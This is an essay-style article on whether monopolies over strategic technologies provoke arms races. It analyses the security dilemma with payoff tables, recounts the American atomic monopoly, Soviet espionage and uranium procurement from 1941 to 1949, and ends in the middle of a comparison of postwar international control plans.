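# Arms races that follow monopolies over strategic technologies, from nuclear weapons to semiconductors

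## The claim that a technology monopoly starts an arms race

A state, or a group of allies acting together, has a technology monopoly when no one else can make or supply that technology. The best-known example is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. States have since held similar positions in uranium enrichment methods, satellite navigation and the machines that make advanced computer chips.

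In an arms race, two or more states build up weapons, or the means to make them, in response to one another. Popular accounts of the Cold War tend to treat the US nuclear monopoly as the cause of the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that nuclear weapons brought influence to the states that had them and led to an arms race. Others now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this possibility alone risks setting off an arms race, even though nobody holds such a monopoly yet.

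### Four steps, any of which can fail

The claim is that a technology monopoly frightens rivals, who respond with espionage and a crash programme, so the monopoly ends sooner than its holder expects and an arms race follows. A crash programme is a state project that gets priority for money, people and materials so that it finishes quickly.

Whether a monopoly causes fear depends a good deal on who holds it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that after Hitler's rise Britain and France each saw the other's new arms as a gain for its own security. A rival may also be unaware of the threat, which Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, list among the few conditions under which a state could pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Another is keeping the project secret, though they think a project of that size would probably be impossible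 to hide.

A frightened state may still decide against a crash programme. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that expects a rival to arm. The state can arm in return, impose sanctions or go to war, but each response also hurts the state that chooses it. If the threatened loss is too small to justify that harm, the state accepts the loss. A state may also lack the time or resources for a crash programme. Hitler decided against one for an atomic bomb in June 1942, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected the work to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons production needed the labour and raw materials.

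A crash programme can also run for years without ending the monopoly. Spies can bring home documents and sometimes samples, but not tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot learn from drawings. Nor can they supply absorption, a country's ability to put a foreign technology into regular production and improve it. The usual measure of how long a monopoly lasts is lead time, the years between the leader's first working version and the follower's. But the claim is that the monopoly ends sooner than its holder *expects*, so testing it also requires knowing what officials forecast. A ten-year lead is shorter than expected if they forecast twenty years, but not if they forecast five.

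The follower may also catch up without starting an arms race. Jervis explains when this is likely by asking how much one side must add to cancel what the other has added. In an invented example where defence has the advantage, 50 new units restore the security that a rival's 100 took away. The rival responds to the 50 with 25, each later response is half the one before, and the two sides together never add more than 200 units. If it instead takes 120 units to offset 100, the responses grow from 120 to 144 to 173, and they keep growing as long as both sides respond at that rate.

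### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe may still arm against each other, because what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe. Herz (1950) named this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, writing about a world that had recently split into two camps and was armed with atom bombs. He traced it to the lack of any authority above the contending groups. Each group gathers power to escape the power of the others, who then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. A fleet large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid foreign coasts, stop foreign trade and cut off foreign colonies, whatever the British intended.

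Jervis treats the choice as a game based on Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. The numbers below are again invented, but they keep Jervis's order of preferences. Each cell gives the state's payoff first and its rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
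|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides prefer mutual restraint. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, while building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds, so a state that puts the chance at 60 per cent will build. If its rival reasons the same way, each ends up with 2 instead of 4.

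Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, the 0 in the table, drives the dilemma more than anything else. If that payoff is −6 instead, because the weapon could destroy the country, restraint makes sense only when *p* exceeds eight ninths. American officials and scientists disagreed about how bad this outcome would be when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

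If building alone is worth 5, more than mutual restraint, trust no longer matters. Each state then does better by building, regardless of what the other does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it fits states that hope to gain by exploiting each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is closer to the stag hunt, and call it a trust dilemma, because informed states that care most about survival would prefer that nobody race and will race only if they believe others will. If so, a reliable way for states to check on each other could prevent the race, but not if one of them wants domination.

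Once a monopoly exists, the leader has already built, so the follower faces the right-hand column of the table, where it gets 0 if it goes without and 2 if it builds. It therefore builds. This is the best argument for the opening steps of the chain, but it relies on the 0, which is an assumption about how dangerous it is to go without. If the leader is an ally, or the technology can do little harm, going without is less dangerous and the follower may have better uses for its money.

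Governments can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after weighing what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but did not consider the possibility that neither would.

### How secrecy makes it worse

A rival that cannot see what the leader has or plans to do with it must guess, and cautious planners overestimate the threat. Secrecy therefore lowers trust and makes falling behind seem more dangerous. Jervis expects inspection to ease the dilemma where each side would cooperate if the other did. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom accept inspection because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn things that would help in attacking it. An agreement needs monitoring good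 enough to catch cheating but not so revealing that it gives the monitoring side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of the period covered only the building of capital ships, the largest warships, which governments could check through espionage.

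AI capabilities are harder to measure than ships are to count. Rendall and colleagues note that the measures are imprecise and frequently wrong, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Intentions are also hard to show. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive arms differ and neither has the advantage.

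A monopoly kept completely secret gives rivals no reason to respond for as long as the secret holds. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders hid this because they feared that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks recounts that a spy ring gave the secret away, and that the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. While the capability was hidden, however, it could not deter the Soviets. A monopoly that rivals know about but cannot measure is probably the most provocative kind, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 was an example.

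### Weapons, methods and services

Other countries fear a monopoly over a weapon because of what the owner could do with it. A monopoly over a production method limits what they can make. Examples include the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and is needed to produce the most advanced chips efficiently. A monopoly over a service such as satellite navigation can cause worry even if the service is open to the whole world, since the owner might switch it off. The payoff table fits weapons best. A country that lacks a production method or depends on a foreign service suffers more from dependence than from exposure to attack. While it would answer a bomb by building its own, it may answer these other monopolies by building a factory or a set of satellites.

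Monopoly holders guard their leads through secrecy and export controls, which people often confuse. Secrecy fails when a spy passes on the knowledge or someone else works it out. Export controls are laws that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and know-how to listed countries or buyers. They can fail even when no secret has leaked, because smugglers deliver the goods, a third country sells them, or the target learns to make its own. They are most effective at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that only one or a few suppliers can perform. Governments cannot hide export controls from the buyers they refuse, and those buyers learn from the refusal how much they depended on the seller.

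Writers on AI draw very different lessons from the bomb, partly because building it took both knowledge and scarce materials. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Some of the writers study secrecy and doubt that it works, since the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited success at best when he urged colleagues to keep quiet about fission, and Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Others focus on inputs and compare AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.

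Chips, unlike bombs, have both civilian and military uses. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, argues that fear rises when outsiders cannot tell the two apart, and that this depends as much on a country's institutions as on the technology. From the 1990s, American officials approved sales to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly strengthen its armed forces. As they found it harder to separate Chinese firms from the Chinese military, they moved towards restrictions on the whole country. The October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were a large step in that direction. Officials said the target was military, but some analysts saw an attempt to block China's economic rise. Kot admits that a single case cannot show whether the theory holds elsewhere.

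### What would count as proof

If a monopoly caused a rival's programme, then without the monopoly the programme would have come later, been smaller, or not existed at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article asserts that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without an American project to steal from. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether Soviet scientists would have built a bomb anyway. Dates can help, because an existing monopoly cannot have caused the start of a programme that was already under way, though it may have increased the programme's funding. But states also react to monopolies that they only expect. Many of the scientists who pressed for the American bomb did so because they feared that Germany would have one first.

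Arms races are also easier to remember than cases where none occurred, because they leave behind arsenals, crises and memoirs. A lead that lasted for decades without incident leaves much less to write about, as does a country that looked at a rival's technology and decided to do without it. Coe and Vaynman study Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These contests account for almost 40 per cent of all the arming in the world over two centuries. Their cost justifies studying them, but a sample of great arms races cannot show how often a monopoly leads to one. Estimating that frequency also requires cases in which the lead lasted or the excluded states never raced.

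In some supposed arms races, only one side was racing. In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to close this "missile gap". A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article compares this with the German bomb, which Hitler had decided not to rush. It uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that fits a state's situation poorly. The article does not blame the scientists of 1942, who had little intelligence to go on.

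Researchers have similar doubts about AI. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, and warn that talk of a race may push China into one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) do not think a race is under way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. According to Hatz, scholars mostly avoid the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. There could still be a narrower contest over chips or military uses of AI.

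Five questions test the chain in any particular case:

1. Did the rival's effort begin before the monopoly? If it did, the monopoly can at most have enlarged it or hurried it along.
2. What did espionage add? Stolen knowledge may have opened a route that the rival lacked, or saved it some time on a route that it had already found.
3. How long was the lead time, and how long had the holder expected it to be?
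4. What was the hardest bottleneck: a material, a machine, or the skill to use them? The answer largely decides what it cost the rival to catch up, and whether secrecy or export controls had any chance of stopping it.
5. Did a race follow, with each side building in response to the other, or did the rival catch up and stop?

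## The American atomic bomb and Soviet espionage, 1941 to 1949

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Soviet scientists had started work on a bomb before the monopoly began, and spies inside the American project helped them finish it.

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms in a chain reaction. To sustain the reaction, it needs either uranium enriched in its rare light form, uranium-235, or plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. It also needs a design that brings the material together fast enough to explode. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium. The bombs tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium and a harder design called implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium inwards. A spy can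 carry a design out of a laboratory on a few sheets of paper, but a country still needs mines, reactors and factories to produce the material.

### From pre-war physics to a crash programme

Soviet physicists began studying chain reactions soon after German scientists discovered fission at the end of 1938. The historian David Holloway describes their work in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Two Leningrad physicists, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, worked out when a chain reaction would occur, and by 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of material rather than tons. They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published openly. Peierls and Otto Frisch had used the same work in a secret memorandum that started the British bomb project.

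Soviet officials ignored a proposal for a uranium bomb that physicists in Kharkov sent to the defence ministry in 1940, and a letter from the director of Khariton's institute urging faster work. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes both, relying on Russian histories and memoirs that appeared after the Soviet collapse. Most Soviet scientists thought practical uses of atomic energy were at least 15 to 20 years away. Fission research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Igor Kurchatov, who would later run the bomb project, went to work protecting ships from magnetic mines.

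In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that an atomic bomb was possible and might take two or three years. Its findings reached Washington and Moscow that October. President Roosevelt heard a summary and told his advisers to go ahead. The Soviet government did not act on the findings. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected that the British had planted the material. Holloway identifies the Soviet source as John Cairncross, one of the spies recruited at Cambridge in the 1930s. Shamberg credits Donald Maclean, another of the Cambridge spies, with an earlier message in September.

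More reports followed, including one about German work. A young physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing articles on fission. He concluded that those countries were building bombs and keeping the work secret, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say so. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive for research into whether a uranium bomb was possible, and a second decree in February 1943 organised the work, with Kurchatov in charge.

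The Soviet project stayed small. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, of whom 25 were scientists. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people. By then Soviet agents had described the American bomb in some detail and predicted a test on 10 July, which took place on 16 July. According to the Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises Holloway's book of that name, Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still felt no urgency.

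The bombing of Hiroshima changed Soviet leaders' minds about the atomic bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree that put the bomb project under a Special Committee led by Beria. A new directorate took over whatever institutes and factories it needed, and no other department could interfere or ask what it was doing. In January 1946, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and not to worry about the expense.

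### What the monopoly changed

The Soviet programme began in September 1942, when no country had a bomb or even a working reactor, so the American monopoly cannot have caused it to begin. Stalin was responding to the atomic projects of Britain, the United States and Germany, which was then invading the Soviet Union. He may have feared that Germany or his own allies would gain a monopoly, but not enough to spend much on preventing it.

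The Soviet bomb project became much larger after August 1945. Soviet leaders had known about the American project for years but had treated their own as laboratory research. Within weeks of Hiroshima, they made it the state's first priority. Without the American bomb, Kurchatov's laboratory would presumably have kept growing, and a Soviet bomb would have come later and at a lower annual cost.

Stalin learned of the American monopoly and of the proof that the weapon worked in the same week, so it is harder to say which he was reacting to. Holloway thinks the monopoly mattered more. In his account, Stalin expected Washington to use the bomb to shape the peace settlement, and wanted his own bomb to prevent this. He did not expect an American attack, because the United States was demobilising and he thought the next great war was 20 or 30 years away. Shamberg gives more weight to Stalin's fear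 of blackmail and even of a nuclear strike. Both accounts fit the first step in the argument about monopolies, in which the rival becomes afraid.

There is also evidence that some of the spending would have happened anyway. After the war Stalin also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet aircraft, none of which the Americans monopolized. He had fought a war of infantry and tanks while others were developing new kinds of weapon, and he wanted to be ready for the next war. A bomb project of some size would have fitted into that programme. Holloway also doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb or sharing control of it, as was proposed during the war, would have persuaded him to do without one.

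### What the spies passed on

In the autumn of 1942 Kurchatov first saw the intelligence, including the MAUD report, which had gone unused for a year. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was more feasible than his colleagues had thought. By July 1943 he had studied 237 reports on the American work. They covered several ways of enriching uranium, two kinds of reactor, the chemistry of uranium and the design of a uranium bomb.

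That total is surprising because the KGB (the later name of Beria's foreign intelligence service) had hardly any sources in the American project at the time. The historian John Earl Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for its officers in the United States in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017). Much of the material may have come through Britain, which exchanged information with the Americans. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, also had its own agents, and historians know very little about them.

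The best source was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and joined its bomb project. He offered to help the Soviet Union after Germany invaded it, and he refused payment. Late in 1943 the British sent him to New York, where he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos. From there he reported that plutonium splits spontaneously too often for the simpler bomb design to work. This was new to Kurchatov, who had no plutonium to measure. In 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb. He returned to Britain in 1946 and kept passing on secrets until 1949, including early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

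Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and approached Soviet intelligence in New York at 19, in the autumn of 1944. He first gave them a report on Los Alamos and its leading scientists, and then information about the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an army machinist, made models for the explosive part of the bomb and knew the shapes of the charges. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. Neither Hall nor Greenglass knew as much as Fuchs, but their information was useful because a single source might have been exaggerating or working for the Americans. Haynes points out that three sources at different levels allowed Moscow to check each against the others.

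The public did not learn of the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from FBI files. Seborer was an army technician with some training in electrical engineering. In 1955, an associate told an FBI informant that Seborer had given the Soviets the "formula" for the bomb. The New York Times later suggested that he knew more than the other three spies. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, rejects this in *Oscar Seborer*. He found that Seborer's unit worked on the circuit that set off all the detonators at the same moment. Seborer would have known that circuit well but little about plutonium or the physics of the explosion, and no record shows what he passed on. Carr judges him about as valuable as Greenglass and far less valuable than Fuchs.

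Soviet agents outside Los Alamos may have mattered more than their obscurity suggests, because producing the fissile material for a bomb was harder than designing one. Russell McNutt, an engineer whom Julius Rosenberg recruited, helped to design the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. George Koval, an American trained in Moscow, worked for the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency, while he was responsible for radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a site in Ohio.

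### How Kurchatov and Beria used the material

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and his colleagues pursued them and admired his intuition. Many of them learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design. Kurchatov also worried that the intelligence reports might be false, so Soviet teams checked them with their own experiments and calculations. He wrote in a letter at the time that intelligence had let them bypass some very laborious stages and had shown them new solutions.

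Khariton, the chief designer, later explained that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one because the government wanted a bomb quickly, the American design had worked, and a failed test would have been a disaster for the people responsible. Stalin and Beria also trusted the American design more than their own scientists. Beria used what he knew of the American bomb to check on the scientists. At the 1949 test, he telephoned a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 and asked whether this one looked the same.

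Soviet work on uranium enrichment shows that documents could not replace tacit knowledge, which engineers had to acquire for themselves. Soviet scientists knew from their spies that gaseous diffusion worked. They also had the Smyth Report, an official history of the American project that the US government published in August 1945, and Shamberg writes that it settled their choice of method. The first Soviet plant began running in 1948, but its machines broke down and the gas decomposed inside them. German engineers, some of whom later became important in centrifuge development, inspected the plant and could not help. Beria gave its managers three months to fix it and told them to prepare dried bread, the usual provisions for prison. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium for weapons until 1951.

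### Why wartime security missed the spies

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American project, had telephones tapped and letters opened. Yet his security force caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). It was looking mainly for Germans. Haynes says American counterintelligence ranked Germany first, Japan and Italy roughly equal second, and the Soviet Union, an ally, fourth. The army also did not tell the FBI about the project for a couple of years. Army and FBI agents following the same scientist once met in the doorway of a restaurant.

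Surveillance worked best against people who met known Soviet officers. After FBI agents saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist in Chicago, with a GRU man, the army called him up and posted him to rural Canada. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, lost his place after a hidden microphone recorded him offering secrets to a communist organiser. The Los Alamos spies had no such contacts and used couriers, such as Hall's college roommate and Harry Gold, an unremarkable Philadelphia chemist who met both Fuchs and Greenglass.

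Groves also relied on compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what their own work required. This probably limited what Greenglass and Seborer could learn. But the scientific staff had wider access, and Fuchs attended meetings that brought several divisions together. Groves accepted this because the bomb would have taken longer if its designers could not talk to one another.

Venona, an American project to decode Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s, exposed the spies. By 1949 the messages pointed to a scientist who had worked first in New York and then at Los Alamos, as Fuchs had. He confessed early in 1950. His description of his courier led the FBI to Gold, who led them to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg. Gold should never have known two agents at the same laboratory, and Haynes thinks that without this mistake the Rosenberg ring might have stayed hidden. Hall,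 who had a different courier, never faced trial, and the public learned about him only when the government released the Venona messages in 1995.

### Uranium

Groves thought he could also protect the monopoly by controlling the ore. The American project had used rich uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, a related metal. He had already tried to keep German stocks out of Soviet hands. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone, and bombers destroyed the plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal.

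The Soviet Union was short of uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the shortage to the years after the revolution, when the government banned private prospecting and left the search to a few scientists. They needed ore to find a use for uranium, but could not get money for ore until they had found one. At the end of 1940 the country had 1.5 tons of uranium. Even after the secret police took over the mines and sent prisoners to work in them, the total in the spring of 1945 was only 430 tons of ore, most of it low-grade. Donkeys and sometimes camels carried ore out of the mountains of Central Asia.

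Kurchatov's first experimental reactor needed about 50 tons of pure uranium. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany in May 1945 and found roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide that the Americans had missed. The oxide supplied the reactor, which started up in Moscow in December 1946. Kurchatov estimated the find had saved a year.

A much larger supply came from the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border between Saxony and Czechoslovakia. In 1946 geologists found very large deposits on the Saxon side, which was in the Soviet zone of Germany. Shamberg's figures, in tons of uranium, show how much the project came to depend on Eastern Europe.

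| Year | From Soviet Central Asia | From Eastern Europe | Eastern Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

Groves's attempt to corner the uranium supply failed partly because the Soviet army happened to occupy Saxony. It also failed because uranium was more widespread than he thought. Governments found it in many kinds of rock once they had a reason to look, and a state that did not care about cost could use ore that no company would have mined. Even the Central Asian mines, which had seemed hopeless in 1945, tripled their output between 1947 and 1949.

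According to official Soviet figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project in 1951. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected for it or mined it in the Soviet Union. At least 200,000 more worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories, reactors and enrichment plants. Tens of thousands of the construction workers were prisoners. At one enrichment plant, a prisoner who exceeded the daily quota by enough could have that day count as three days of the sentence. The wartime American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, not counting miners in the Congo.

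### How much time espionage saved

In November 1950, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave one of the first public estimates of how far Fuchs had brought the Soviet bomb forward. He said one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), a New Zealand newspaper report of an interview he gave to an American magazine. He reasoned that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make a bomb, and that Fuchs was their equal. This explains why the loss was serious but not how Dean arrived at the number. The estimate also depended on how quickly the Soviet project would have progressed without Fuchs, and Dean knew very little about that project.

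Holloway, who used Soviet documents and interviews with the scientists, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the American project, which implies that espionage saved about two or three years. He bases this on the quality of Soviet physics. Between 1939 and 1941, Soviet physicists had gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for an explosion, and the same group later developed hydrogen bombs largely on its own.

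Russian accounts usually give a lower figure. Several of the publications Shamberg consulted say copying the American design saved a year. Khariton agreed that the design came from Fuchs, but he and his colleague Yurii Smirnov endorsed a statement by the Russian foreign intelligence service that spies had played only a secondary role. They were answering retired intelligence officers who had presented themselves as the true fathers of the bomb, so both sides had reputations to defend. Mark Kramer, director of Cold War studies at Harvard, thinks the scientists gained more from espionage than they liked to admit (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*).

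The Russian estimate covers the design alone, Dean's covers one man, and Holloway's covers all the intelligence, so the smaller figures could be right without making the larger one wrong.

The American design alone probably saved the Soviets less than two years. Soviet scientists were developing their own version, which they tested in 1951. It weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was about twice as powerful. Khariton and Smirnov say that copying the American bomb had slowed this work, so the Soviet design might have been ready sooner if it had come first. But its designers already knew from Fuchs that implosion worked, and they might have taken longer without that knowledge.

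Plutonium production also limited how soon the Soviet Union could test a bomb. By January 1949 Khariton's team had solved the main design problems, but the reactor that made the plutonium broke down repeatedly and spent the first months of the year under repair. The finished plutonium parts arrived only at the beginning of August, and the test took place that month. A stolen design could therefore have saved time only if the Soviets' own design would have been ready later than the plutonium.

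Intelligence about production may therefore have mattered as much as the blueprint. Haynes argues that the Americans had tried many methods, some of them expensive failures, and that the Soviets saved a great deal of money and time by learning which to avoid. Wellerstein is more doubtful. Soviet scientists repeated the work to check it and had to solve most of the problems of making fissile material themselves, so he thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify. A total of one to three years seems reasonable, though nobody can test it. By Kurchatov's estimate, 100 tons of captured German uranium oxide saved about as much time as the American design.

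### The American forecasts

American officials disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science in Washington, wrote in September 1944 that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves gave estimates of up to twenty years. In 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. It repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September.

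The longer forecasts affected policy. The foreword to Shamberg's study argues that containment, the American strategy of holding back Soviet expansion, assumed about another decade without a Soviet bomb. Stalin seems to have understood this. According to the director of the Central Asian mines, Stalin said the Americans expected to have 10 to 15 years and had built their strategy on it.

Groves's forecast depended on his beliefs about uranium and his low opinion of Soviet industry. He thought other countries would eventually get the bomb despite secrecy. As Wellerstein explains, he expected secrecy to make them spend more and wait longer, because they would have to reinvent so much industrial know-how. He was right about the know-how, as the diffusion plant showed, but he underestimated how much a dictatorship would spend to acquire it, even in a ruined country.

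Other forecasters had little information. Since the mid-1930s, Soviet physicists had published mostly in Soviet journals that few people abroad could read, so Western scientists did not know how good their Soviet counterparts were. Stalin kept the success of the 1946 reactor secret. The CIA made its 1948 estimate before anyone had identified Fuchs as a spy.

Espionage explains only part of the error. If Holloway is right, a Soviet Union without spies would have tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952, still earlier than the date the CIA thought most probable and more than a decade before the end of the twenty years Groves had predicted. Bush and Conant came much closer without knowing about the spies, because they assumed that competent physicists elsewhere could do what the Americans had done. Kurchatov, who knew more about the Soviet project than anyone, was too optimistic. He first scheduled the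 bomb for 1947, and Beria had to explain the delays to Stalin.

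## Failed international control, the hydrogen bomb and the growth of the arsenals

A few scientists and officials predicted a nuclear arms race before the first bomb exploded. They tried to prevent it by putting atomic energy under international control, but failed. Most of the build-up came after 1949, when the Soviet test ended the American monopoly. The United States had 170 warheads that year, about half of one per cent of the number it would have in 1967.

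### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the British and American atomic bomb project when he escaped to England in the autumn of 1943. He had close friends among Soviet physicists. According to a recollection of him at Los Alamos in The New York Review of Books, he was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood, and he expected an arms race. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, which warned of "a perpetual menace to human security" unless governments agreed on control in time.

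Bohr wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet government about the bomb project before they had a weapon to threaten it with. He thought the approach itself would build trust. Every country would then open its science and its major industrial and military works to the others, so that nobody could prepare a bomb in secret. He did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing plants. In the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the idea and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet agents had by then been reporting on the project for almost three years, so the decision kept little from Stalin.

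In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory considered in *The Franck Report* whether the United States could stay safe without an international agreement (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They expected secrecy to protect the country for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. They also thought the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, was very unlikely to lack uranium. American industry could make more and better bombs than anyone else's, but they warned that a weaker enemy who feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first. They expected the race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

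The first of those forecasts was almost exactly right. The second was too short, since the Soviet arsenal was still far smaller in 1962.

The Franck Report is best known for proposing that the United States show the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. For readers who thought international control was hopeless, it recommended delaying even a demonstration, so that other countries would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that the weapon worked. Stalin's behaviour gives this argument some support. He knew about the bomb from his spies but kept his project small until Hiroshima. A public demonstration might have alarmed him as much as the bombing did.

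### From international ownership to the Baruch Plan

In December 1945 the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, provided that it reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. Acheson's committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, as their physicist.

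Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected inspection as the main safeguard in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They reasoned that if any country could mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what it meant to do with the product. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every uranium mine, enrichment plant and plutonium reactor, and do all research on atomic explosives. A country that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose, so the mine itself would be a warning, or "red light". Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and run power reactors on fuel treated to make it hard to use in bombs. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country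 could seize them all if the system collapsed.

Under the consultants' plan, the United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, with the design of the bomb near the end. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee calculated that even the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that was otherwise five years from a bomb.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch revised it to return mining and refining to private companies and added punishments that no country could veto. He presented it on 14 June 1946, and five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a rival plan.

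| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main safeguard** | International ownership of mines and dangerous plants | International control of dangerous plants, inspection of the rest | A treaty banning the bomb |
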